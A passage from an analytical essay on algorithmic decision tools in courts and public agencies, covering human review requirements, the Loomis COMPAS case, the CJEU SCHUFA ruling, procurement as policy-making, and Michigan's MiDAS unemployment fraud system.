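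Applied to bail, the idea might lead to a rule that automatically releases everyone below a certain risk score, while judges decide all other cases without seeing a score. Each decision would then come from either the rule or a judge, and nobody could present a judge's hurried approval of a recommendation as a safeguard. Legislators would also have to authorise the automatic releases openly, whereas a court can now reach much the same result informally when its judges approve every recommendation.

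The state has appointed the judge, not the software, to decide and to give reasons, and this is a reason for strict separation however capable language models become. Part of the case for separation relies instead on descriptions of what models could not do a few years ago, which is a poor basis for a permanent boundary.

The boundary is hard to draw, though. Summarizing a witness statement looks like office work, but whoever writes the summary decides which parts of the statement the judge will not read. Strict separation would also rule out some arrangements that seem to work, such as the AI assistant that helped law students check debt cases in the Los Angeles experiment.

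Delegated tasks need oversight as well. Software that anonymises judgments can expose a protected witness if it misses one name. The CCJE warns that AI used to schedule hearings may introduce bias, for instance by allocating cases according to the parties' characteristics instead of at random. The AI Act requires less protection for some of this work. Its preamble, quoted in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities", such as anonymisation and communication between staff, from the high-risk class. A court that adopts a strict division could therefore give AI the most freedom in the tasks that receive the least scrutiny. It should at least test those tools on its own documents and recheck a sample of their output.

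### What judges and the UN are asking for

Both judges' representatives and the UN's expert would give judges a role beyond reviewing outputs. The CCJE believes judges should be involved in the purchase, design and control of court technology, through judicial councils or otherwise, and should have to agree to its introduction. It considers this especially important where a justice ministry runs the courts, alone or jointly with the judiciary.

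The opinion also recommends that courts pilot new technology before introducing it fully, since nobody can predict all its effects. Design teams should come from several disciplines and consider the needs of lawyers and the public as well as judges. Legislatures and civil society should be able to scrutinise the design, and the parties should be able to challenge the technology's use in their own case. The CCJE wants training to keep judges up to date, because their agreement means little unless they understand what they are agreeing to.

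Satterthwaite gives judges a larger role, arguing that the judicial branch "must be responsible" for adopting any innovation that might affect judges' decisions. Judges should also have the authority and opportunity to consult technologists, lawyers and the public about which systems to use, if any. Satterthwaite put the point more strongly in the UN's October 2025 press release on the report, which New Zealand's Scoop carried as *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use* (2025), calling for human judges to "make decisions about the design and deployment of AI tools".

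The two positions would lead to different procedures. If judges only have to agree, the ministry can still define the problem, choose the product and present the judges with a finished proposal to accept or refuse. If the judiciary is responsible, it can begin by asking whether it needs software at all. Satterthwaite wants courts to ask this and to consider whether another solution carries less risk. With that responsibility, the judiciary also has to find the money and expertise, and it can't blame the ministry when the system fails.

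Most judiciaries are far from ready to oversee AI. Satterthwaite cites a 2023 UNESCO survey in which up to 44% of "judicial operators" had used AI for work, while only 9% of respondents said their organisation had issued guidelines on it. Judges who try a chatbot on their own initiative have in effect decided to adopt it for the people in their courtroom, without a contract, a test or anyone else's knowledge.

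Judicial control of adoption has two weaknesses that more training won't fix. Judges with long case lists have a personal interest in software that shortens them, which can conflict with the interests of defendants, who have no seat on a judicial council. Judges may also have to rule on the system later. If a defendant argues that its score is discriminatory, the challenge may come before a judge who helped choose the system, or before that judge's close colleagues. A large country can send the case to a judge who had no part in the purchase, but in a small one nearly every senior judge may have been involved.

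### Who should do which job

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining system approval, monitoring in use and case-by-case review according to the stakes, with individual cases reviewed where the sums are large or the people affected are vulnerable. Decisions about detention are serious enough to need all three.

The assignment below is based on what each candidate can see and lawfully decide, not on a trial comparing different overseers. A small court may have to share its experts with other courts.

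| Job | Who should do it | Who should check them | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of each case | The judge who hears it | The parties' lawyers and an appeal court | A busy judge may approve outputs routinely, and no judge can see a fault that is spread across many cases |
| System-wide monitoring | Technical experts employed by the judiciary, with a panel of judges for legal questions | An outside authority that can demand the vendor's records and test the software | Good experts are expensive, and figures on overrides could become a means of disciplining judges |
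| Decision to adopt, keep or drop a system | A council of judges with the power to refuse, advised by technical experts, defence lawyers and the public | The legislature and civil society, using published information about the system | Judges may favour software that shortens their lists, and may later have to rule on challenges to it |

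## What a review requirement does to responsibility

A court that makes its judges review a risk score also changes what everyone else has to answer for. If a score leads to a bad decision, the officials who chose it can point to the judge, and so can the vendor. Green argues that requiring review can therefore do harm, although each review looks like an extra precaution. The argument has three premises:

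1. The promise of review makes a weak system acceptable. Officials, courts or the public approve a system that they would otherwise have rejected or sent back for repair.
2. Review does not repair the weakness.
3. When the system harms someone, the reviewer takes the blame for choices that managers and vendors made.

Whether review makes things worse depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose judges working alone get 100 of 1,000 bail cases wrong, a risk score used alone gets 160 wrong, and judges who review the score get 120 wrong. If the court would have bought the score anyway and used it without review, the review requirement prevents 40 errors. If the court bought the score only because judges would review it, there are now 20 more errors than before the purchase. So Green's argument can hold even where reviewers correct some of the system's errors, but only if the promise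 of review changed the decision to buy.

The Dane County trial is some evidence against the second premise, because the judge's review there seems to have prevented most of the harm a weak score could have caused.

### How the promise of review wins acceptance

Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers receive. According to Green, the agency praises the algorithm as objective and precise, but answers critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff must review. These defences are in tension because the algorithm's precision does little for jobseekers unless staff usually follow it, but if they follow it closely, the critics' worries about its errors stand.

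Green makes a similar objection to agencies that treat frequent overrides as a safeguard. If officials don't trust an algorithm's predictions, they should improve it or stop using it. If it leaves out a factor that the decision requires, they should add that factor or stop using the algorithm. The first point is persuasive, but the second is too demanding, because a judge will always hear things in court that no vendor could have put in the data. Even a sound algorithm may need someone to supply that information.

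### *State v. Loomis*

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016), prosecutors alleged that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider the dismissed charges at sentencing.

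The judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its scales, which cover misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The same report warned that the scores should not be used to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to lock someone up. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to use them in setting the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and imposed two consecutive sentences that included six years in confinement.

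Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His main complaint was that nobody could check the score's accuracy, because the vendor, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described groups rather than individuals and took gender into account. A defence expert testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge replied that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score.

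The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record listed in the COMPAS report, though not the formula that turned them into a score. Otherwise, it relied heavily on judges. The state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider the scores when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but not as the deciding factor. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

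The court also required any report containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings. These state that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies have raised questions about bias against minorities, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. A judge who reads them learns that a score may be wrong, but not how much to discount it.

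A sentencing judge cannot remove the problems either. The corrections department chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, and four years later nobody had completed a validation study there. The department could commission one, but the judge could only read that it was missing.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the Supreme Court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers, and the majority had refused a brief from Northpointe. A busy trial judge is unlikely to understand the tool better.

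Green considers the court's reasoning circular. The court valued risk tools because they could improve sentencing, yet it upheld this sentence because the score had not affected it. There is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if scores do change sentences, someone has to show that they are good enough to do so.

This criticism of the court's rule is slightly too strong. Suppose a defendant's record would support either electronic monitoring or monthly meetings with a probation officer, and a low score leads the judge to choose the meetings. The judge has followed the rule because other factors independently support that choice, but the score still changed the outcome. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack made a similar distinction in a separate opinion, which allowed judges to "consider" COMPAS among other factors but not to "rely" on it. But the second half of Green's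 objection still applies to the example. If a score changes which lawful option a defendant receives, there should be evidence that it is accurate, and a judge's freedom to ignore the score doesn't provide that evidence.

Green's criticism fits the Loomis decision better. The trial judge gave the assurance about the sentence only after Loomis had challenged it, and people often fail to notice how a score has shifted their attention. The judge may have been right, since the other reasons for prison were substantial, but the Supreme Court had no way to test the claim. If appeal courts accept such assurances, defendants will find it very hard to show that a score did any harm.

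The ruling also had commercial value for Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, which could now cite a state supreme court's approval of a product that the justices admitted they could not evaluate. Its announcement to customers, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, stated in its headline that the court had affirmed the tool's use in sentencing, though it also quoted the condition that judges use the tool properly.

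### Who takes the blame

Detroit police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched his face to a suspect's. Green describes it as the first known US arrest to result from a faulty match. Representatives of all three companies that had produced the system blamed its users. On national television, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy" investigative work rather than the facial recognition. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

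The investigators deserved some of that blame, because they arrested someone based on a match that was clearly wrong. But by Green's account, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, 100 matches would include four right ones. If a very good investigator kept those four and rejected nine in ten of the wrong matches, about ten wrong matches would remain, so roughly seven in ten of the remaining suspects would be the wrong person. Disciplining a detective does not fix this, but the chief could have replaced the system, stopped using it or forbidden arrests without other evidence.

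In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person closest to a complex system takes the blame for its failure, despite having little control over it, and the system keeps its good reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from a misleading reading elsewhere. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filter that clogged and set off the accident.

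Autopilot certification, which Elish discusses in connection with the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, is closer to a review requirement. Under the standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, only the pilot counts as having failed. A court could create the same situation by declaring a risk score safe because a judge reviews it, since every bad outcome would then count as the judge's mistake.

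The person operating a machine doesn't always get the blame when it fails. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give several patients massive overdoses. Press reports blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. Elish's article is also about how Americans perceive blame, not who is legally liable.

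The idea fits a welfare clerk with a daily quota better than it fits a judge, who can disregard a score and question the defendant. Judges can still be held responsible for other people's choices. The outcome of Loomis's appeal depended on how the judge had used COMPAS, and the corrections department did not have to justify choosing it.

### When a signature takes a decision outside the rules

Review can also remove a legal protection. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only "solely" automated decisions, and Green warns that such laws may encourage institutions to add a reviewer who changes nothing.

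The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed part of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

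If the court had accepted that answer, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender had never seen the formula. The CJEU avoided this result by treating the score itself as a decision. SCHUFA calculated it automatically, and according to the referring German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. When others draw strongly on a score in this way, the agency may produce it only under one of the exceptions in Article 22 and with the safeguards attached to that exception.

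The Wisconsin court treats too much reliance on a score as the judge's error, while the CJEU's ruling imposes duties on the organisation that produced the score when decision-makers rely heavily on it.

The ruling has limits. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it depends on a factual finding about how banks behaved. A lender that approved a third of its low-scoring applicants after properly reviewing their finances could argue that its own staff made the decisions. A legal commentary on Mondaq likewise concludes that Article 22 does not apply if a bank employee really deliberates, but can apply if the employee only appears to. It would be hard to prove that a court like Dane County's relied strongly on the recommendation, because it changed few of the judge's decisions. And because the ruling interprets the GDPR, a criminal defendant would have to persuade a court to read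 the EU's separate directive on criminal cases in the same way.

The CJEU has since strengthened the right to an explanation. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, CK could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the company that made it claimed that its algorithm was a trade secret. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the court confirmed that people are entitled to all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which such a system uses their data. Mike (2026) argues in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, based on SCHUFA and national cases, that organisations need explainable AI to meet their transparency duties. Loomis had asked for similar information about COMPAS and did not get it.

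### What a reviewer still provides

There are good reasons to keep a human reviewer, and Green does not propose letting algorithms decide alone. A person who objects to a decision needs someone to address. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, warns that human oversight can become "an empty procedural shell", partly because an institution can easily document it by logging that somebody pressed a button. But Koulu also explains that the law gives a human decision-maker both the power to decide and the responsibility for a fair process, and that people's sense of being heard depends on meeting one.

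A judge's reasons also make a decision easier to appeal. Abrahamson wanted judges to record the strengths, weaknesses and relevance of any risk tool they considered, partly so that appeal courts would have something to review.

These benefits require a judge who can explain the result and change it, but they don't depend on how many of the system's errors the judge catches. An employee of OQ's bank could have met OQ in person and still been unable to say why the score was low. Schwemer and Koivisto ask on Verfassungsblog whether a person's mere presence creates accountability or is largely symbolic, and in OQ's case it would have been symbolic. A right to request review afterwards is also limited because many people lack the knowledge or money to use it.

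The law sometimes requires a human to decide. If only a judge may impose a sentence, software can't do so, however accurate it becomes. That is a strong reason to have a judge decide, but it doesn't justify giving the judge a software-generated score, because a judge who decides without one also satisfies the law.

Institutions can also improve weak review. Green calls the possible gains an open empirical question, and Green's suggestions include testing tools that support a decision without recommending one. Spatola warns that review can turn into "procedural theater" but wants agencies to strengthen it. They would test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and monitor over-reliance after launch. A court that ran these tests would learn whether the second premise holds for its own judges.

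Green replies that better review could make matters worse in one respect, because it would make an unjust system harder to oppose. This objection is fair for facial recognition used to watch a neighbourhood constantly, which could become more oppressive as it became more accurate. It is much weaker for a bail score whose main fault is that it is often wrong, because the public would have good reason to be reassured if judges reliably corrected those errors.

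### Which premises survive

The evidence supports a modest version of the first premise. Agencies in Austria and Allegheny County have defended contested systems by pointing to human discretion, and Wisconsin's highest court relied on that discretion when it approved such a system. But these examples don't show how many institutions would have refused a system without the promise of review, so nobody can say how often a review requirement leaves people worse off.

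The second premise is false as a general claim, because some reviewers do correct a weak system's errors. It holds for weaknesses that a reviewer cannot correct, such as a secret formula, a missing validation study or a use that would be unjust even if every output were accurate. The third premise describes a real danger, but institutions can reduce it, as the CJEU did by placing duties on the credit agency.

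The surviving argument is a strong reason not to use human review to justify adopting a system, but only a weak reason not to have a reviewer. Wisconsin could have kept its judges' discretion and also required the corrections department to validate COMPAS before any judge saw a score. The department would then have been accountable for choosing the tool, and the judge would have been accountable for the sentence.

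## What is settled when a system is bought

When Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS, it also accepted the tool's way of comparing men with women. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) found no sign that officials had considered how the tool should use gender, and concluded that the state left the decision to the vendor. Loomis later asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. In 2017 the federal government's lawyer conceded that the use of gender in such scores was a serious constitutional question, but advised against hearing the case because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The court declined to hear it.

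Wisconsin explained that COMPAS assesses everyone in the same way and then compares each person with a group of their own gender. Suppose a man and a woman both have a raw score of 60, and "high risk" means the top fifth of the comparison group. If 60 is higher than 85% of women's scores but only 65% of men's, only the woman is high risk. If the vendor compares everyone with one mixed group, and 60 is higher than 75% of its scores, neither is high risk. A third design would estimate each person's chance of a new arrest, using gender as one of the inputs. If women are arrested again less often than men with the same record, the woman would get a lower estimate than the man.

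A statistician could defend any of these designs, yet they treat the same two people differently. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that choosing among them is a legal and political decision, because under American equal protection law a gain in accuracy alone does not justify classifying people by gender. A judge who sees "high risk" beside the woman's name can't tell which design produced it.

### How a purchase makes policy

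Mulligan and Bamberger apply the same reasoning to machine-learning systems in general. These systems make predictions from patterns in past data, and somebody has to decide what they will predict, from which data, and how cautiously. If a US federal agency made these choices in a regulation, it would usually have to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. Contracts are exempt from that procedure, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge one. Officials therefore judge the purchase by its price and the fairness of the competition, and treat the software as a tool for carrying out policy made by someone else.

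The choice of what a system predicts shows how much policy can be decided in a purchase. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but no database records undetected crimes, so vendors predict arrests instead. If 30% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first and a third in the second, the arrest rates are 15% and 10%. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would rate people in the first neighbourhood as one and a half times as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

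The data used to build a system matter too. In 2007, five years before Wisconsin chose COMPAS, researchers examined the tool for California's corrections department and recommended against it. They doubted that formulas derived from a sample of New York probationers would work for California's prisoners and parolees. They also found little evidence that the tool measured what its makers said it measured. Their study suggests that, before any Wisconsin judge saw a score, a buyer could have seen some of the weaknesses that later troubled the state's justices.

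Using one model for everybody is another policy choice. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores that served East African Muslims from accepting food stamps, because its fraud-detection system had flagged large purchases made minutes apart, often for round-dollar amounts. According to a newspaper report that Mulligan and Bamberger cite, many families had no car and shopped together, and they bought halal meat in bulk and ordered it by price instead of weight. The system's designers had assumed that fraud looks the same in every community.

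Secrecy often hides such choices from the public, but sometimes officials don't know about them either. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 public agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County could supply both the algorithm and a detailed account of its development. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how they would measure success, so they could hardly have given the public good reasons for buying it.

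Mulligan and Bamberger want public consultation for only some software purchases. *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that they borrow two tests American courts apply to agency decisions, namely whether the decision limits the agency's future discretion and whether legal consequences follow from it. A program that sorts incoming post would meet neither test. A bail score is a harder case, because the judge remains free to ignore it. In Dane County the recommendations changed few decisions, so buying the tool set little policy there. The argument that a purchase sets policy is stronger when the software decides by itself, or when the people reviewing it can't see the choice they would need to correct.

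Judges made hidden policy long before they had software. A judge who is quietly lenient towards mothers, for example, doesn't have to announce it. But a vendor's choice can affect every defendant in a state, while a judge's habit affects only that judge's cases. A lawyer can also ask a judge to explain a decision, whereas nobody in the courtroom may be able to explain the vendor's choice.

### A threshold sets the reviewer's workload

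Many systems give every case a score and flag those above a threshold for a person to check. Suppose a benefits agency screens 1,000 claims a day for fraud and has two reviewers with six hours each to check flagged claims, or 720 minutes in total.

| | System flags 5% of claims | System flags 20% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to review each day | 50 | 200 |
| Time for each claim | 14.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
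| Claims that nobody reviews | 950 | 800 |
| Reviewers needed at 10 minutes a claim | 1.4 | 5.6 |

Whoever sets the threshold therefore also decides how carefully the reviewers can work. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the agency can work out the largest share of claims it can afford to flag:

Largest share = reviewers' minutes ÷ (claims × minutes per check) = 720 ÷ (1,000 × 10) = 7.2%

At 20%, the reviewers would either rush or fall behind by 128 claims a day. Flagging more claims catches more fraud and may still be right, but the agency would need to hire about four more people. A vendor that promises to find more fraud may leave the cost of hiring them out of its bid.

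The threshold also limits which errors reviewers can correct. They can clear an honest claimant the system flagged, but they never see the fraudulent claims it missed.

Buyers sometimes use whatever threshold the vendor has set. By default, Amazon's face recognition product, Rekognition, reported a match when its confidence was at least 80%. The American Civil Liberties Union used that setting to compare members of Congress with a database of people who had been arrested. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, about 5%. Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for many police uses, but a police force that hadn't read it would have started at 80%.

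Mulligan and Bamberger rightly call the choice of threshold a policy decision, but it doesn't have to be permanent. An agency can change the threshold in minutes if the contract gives it access to the setting and its staff know the setting exists. It also needs test results at several thresholds to choose a better one without guessing.

### MiDAS

Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud shows what can happen when an agency builds a bad rule into software and lets the software act on it. In 2011 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing new software with private contractors. It wanted the software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible, according to Justia's summary of a federal appeal ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The software, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), cost $52 million. The news site Bridge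 Michigan (2021) reports that it was designed to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review from the process. In a later lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, had key roles in developing and introducing MiDAS.

MiDAS used logic trees, which are fixed chains of if-then rules, so its faults did not come from machine learning. It handled a case in these steps:

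1. It compared a person's claim with what employers had reported. It took the person's income for a whole quarter and spread it evenly over the weeks.
2. If the result conflicted with the claim, it flagged the person for possible fraud.
3. It sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire to answer within ten days.
4. It made a finding of fraud if the person chose certain answers or did not reply.
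5. It issued a notice and started collecting repayments and penalties, which could include seizing tax refunds and part of a person's wages.

The first step could make an honest claim look suspicious. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining eight. She truthfully reports no income for those eight weeks. MiDAS divides $6,500 by 13 and assigns $500 in earnings to each of those weeks.

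The questionnaire gave her little protection. The Associated Press (2017) reported a class action alleging that the software sent its questions to online accounts that people never checked. If so, their failure to answer would have counted against them. The Sugar Law Center's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well* says that answering "I needed the money" could lead to an accusation of fraud. The center had sued the state over the system, but the claim comes from Bridge Michigan's reading of court records and legislative testimony. A judge quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database said that the state's previous system had sent adequate notices, while those from MiDAS were deficient and had much less human oversight, if any.

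MiDAS worked without human backup from October 2013 until August 2015. The agency later rechecked its fraud findings and published these figures:

| Announcement | Who made the original finding | Findings rechecked | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 (interim) | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (final) | Computer | 40,195 | 85% |
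| August 2017 (final) | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% often quoted as the system's error rate covers only the first batch. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports 20,965 reversals out of 22,427 cases in that batch. The final figures, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), imply that about 70% of the 62,784 findings were wrong. They leave out 4,955 cases that people had already appealed.

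A reversal also doesn't always mean the person was entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might have owed a repayment, but not a fraud penalty. The agency carried out the review itself, so it was judging its own work.

The error rate was 85% without investigators and 44% with them, but this doesn't show that investigators halved it, because cases were not assigned to the two groups at random. The cases with investigators also involved contact with the claimant, as the agency explained in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), so they may have included fewer people who had never seen the questions.

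The figures also leave out everyone the investigators cleared, because the agency rechecked only findings of fraud. Suppose the investigators received the same mix of cases as the computer decided alone, with 85% of the accusations wrong, and never cleared a real fraudster. To reduce the share of wrong findings to 44%, they would have had to clear about 86% of the people MiDAS had wrongly accused. But if only 44% of the accusations they received were wrong, they could have cleared nobody and the published figure would be the same. It is therefore impossible to tell from the figures whether the investigators caught most of the computer's false accusations or none of them.

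Even so, the recheck reversed about 9,900 findings that an investigator had handled. The interim figures in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) suggest why. In 72% of the reversals at that point, or about 4,950 cases, the fraud finding came from averaging wages over a quarter, which was agency practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. An investigator who applied the practice correctly would still have reached the wrong result, and the weekly records that could have settled the matter were often hard to get from employers.

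Appeals revealed the problem but did not end it. In April 2014, an administrative law judge blamed a fraud finding on a "glitch" in MiDAS, according to the trade magazine Government Technology. The judge could help that claimant, but MiDAS continued to decide cases without human involvement for another 15 months.

Someone who knew how seasonal or temporary workers are paid could have objected to the averaging rule when the agency wrote its specification. A test on a few hundred old claims with known weekly wages would probably have exposed the problem too. The agency could also have bought the same software but used it only to suggest cases to staff, which would have prevented some of the harm. In August 2015, it stopped the automatic findings and left the decisions to trained staff.

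### When each fault first shows

The table below uses the purchase stages described at the beginning, from the first statement of need to renewal. "Cheap" means that a correction takes new wording, a changed setting or a single new order, without reopening many past decisions. The placements are judgments based on the cases in the preceding sections, and a particular product may differ.

| Fault | Earliest stage at which someone can see it | Last stage at which it is cheap to correct |
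|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable purpose: the court wants a risk score, but text reminders would solve the problem | Need | Decision to buy |
| Wrong target: the score predicts arrests, but the court needs to know about offending | Specification | Contract, before anyone signs |
| Group bias | Choice of vendor, if bidders must show results for each group | Testing, if the court can still refuse the product |
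| Missing logs | Specification | Contract, before anyone signs |
| Error in one case | Output review | Output review, before the order takes effect |
| Later change in performance | Use | Use, if someone is monitoring and the vendor must make repairs |
| Misuse: staff use a score for a decision it was not made for | Specification, when the court lists who will see the score | Use, before the first real cases |

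A system can test well even if it predicts the wrong thing. If a vendor builds a score to predict arrests and tests it against arrests, the results may look excellent. Someone has to ask whether arrests are the right thing to predict, which takes knowledge of policing more than of statistics.

Misuse is often foreseeable, as it was in Loomis's case. The corrections department could have kept the scores out of reports that judges read at sentencing, which would have been more reliable than a warning that the prosecutor disregarded.

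A court still needs judges and monitoring however carefully it buys a system, because no check before launch can find mistakes in defendants' files that don't exist yet or detect a change that comes two years later. The contract affects how quickly the court can act on the problems they find.

### What it costs to change course

A buyer can be less careful if it can easily replace a bad product. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models that anyone can download. They warned that removing such models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

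The chairs' foreword to the report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) gives weaker support for that figure. The years and billions it mentions were for removing network equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme. The chairs fear that AI will follow the same pattern, but they write that replacing products built on a model "can take months of work". They also want to restrict these models, which gives them a reason to emphasise the consequences of delay.

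Companies' experience of replacing models varies widely. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash, a food delivery company, told the committees that it would need about six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had replaced a model in a working system during the past year, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% said it took more than a month, and only 13% found it almost effortless. For 45%, either performance fell and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the old model.

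Engineers often design instructions, tools and tests for one model, and a new model may respond to them differently. A company that has trained a model further on its own examples also has to repeat that training if it switches. Sometimes the buyer doesn't know which model it has. Anysphere sold a coding model under its own name, and the public learned that it was built on a Chinese one only after an independent developer identified it.

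These are private companies replacing a component, and a court would probably need longer. It might have to hold a new competition for the contract, repeat its tests and retrain its judges. Meanwhile, it would have to keep scoring defendants with the old system or work without one. Replacing the software also wouldn't help people the old version had already harmed.

Michigan spent years on that second task. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports a further legal settlement of $20 million, for which people had waited nearly nine years. In *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023), the agency announced that it had chosen the consulting firm Deloitte to replace its claims technology for $78 million. The agency also described the old technology as antiquated, so that price cannot be attributed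 to the MiDAS faults alone.

### When oversight has to begin before the purchase

Four things determine whether a later safeguard can deal with a fault. If the fault doesn't show in a single output, the reviewer will miss it, as the Dutch probation officers did. If it repeats across cases, correcting one file leaves the cause in place, and more people are harmed until someone finds it. If the harm comes before an appeal, as it does when a defendant waits in jail, winning the appeal repairs only part of the harm. And if the system is costly to remove, managers may keep it despite the fault.

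A fault with only one of these traits can be tolerable. Speech recognition software might misspell the same name at every hearing, but people in the room can see and correct the mistake. A fault is dangerous when it is hidden, repeated, and harms people before they can appeal, so the court has to check for such faults before the first real case. It can do this after the purchase, during testing, if it can still reject the product or have it repaired at little cost. Otherwise, it has to check before anyone signs the contract. Since the right to run tests and reject the product usually depends on the contract, the court has to think about these faults early even if it examines the software later.

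A careful examination also costs money, and a court can estimate whether it is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the product has a serious hidden fault, s the chance that the examination finds it, H the harm the fault would do before anyone noticed, and U the cost of undoing the purchase. If the court would act on the result, an examination that costs C is worthwhile when:

p × s × (H + U) > C

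Suppose an examination costs $200,000, one product in ten has such a fault, and the examiners would find it half the time. The examination is then worthwhile if H and U together exceed $4 million. If undoing the purchase would cost $1 million, the harm must exceed $3 million. In a state with 20,000 bail decisions a year, a fault that wrongly detains 1% of people and stays hidden for two years would affect 400 defendants, so the state would have to value avoiding each wrongful detention at more than $7,500.

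A small court that makes 500 decisions a year would have only ten such defendants in two years. With the same costs, it would have to value each detention at $300,000 to justify paying for the whole examination itself. Its defendants face the same risk as defendants elsewhere, so small courts that want the same product should share the examination.

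## How people can take part in choosing a system

Suppose a state is considering buying a bail score for its courts. The table shows one way to involve the people the purchase would affect, assuming a council of judges makes the final decision.

| Stage | Who takes part | What they decide | Record they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI | The council, defence lawyers, prosecutors and people who have faced a bail hearing | Whether the problem calls for software | A published justification, the public's comments and the council's reply |
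| Specification | The same groups, with a statistician and a procurement officer | What the score predicts, from which data, and which errors matter most | A specification with a reason for each choice |
| Comparison of vendors | Technical staff, a few judges and an outside evaluator | Which products go to trial | Marks for each bid, with the vendors' own test results |
| Reviewer trial | Judges who will use the product, and the outside evaluator | Whether review removes enough errors | Results for every product, including the failures |
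| Contract | The court's lawyers and technical staff | What the vendor must supply, disclose and allow | A public contract, with only genuine secrets left out |
| Acceptance | Technical staff, who report to the council | Whether the installed product matches the one in the trial | A signed test report |
| Major update or renewal | The council, after new tests | Whether to go on using the system | A new approval with an expiry date |

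### Whether to use AI at all

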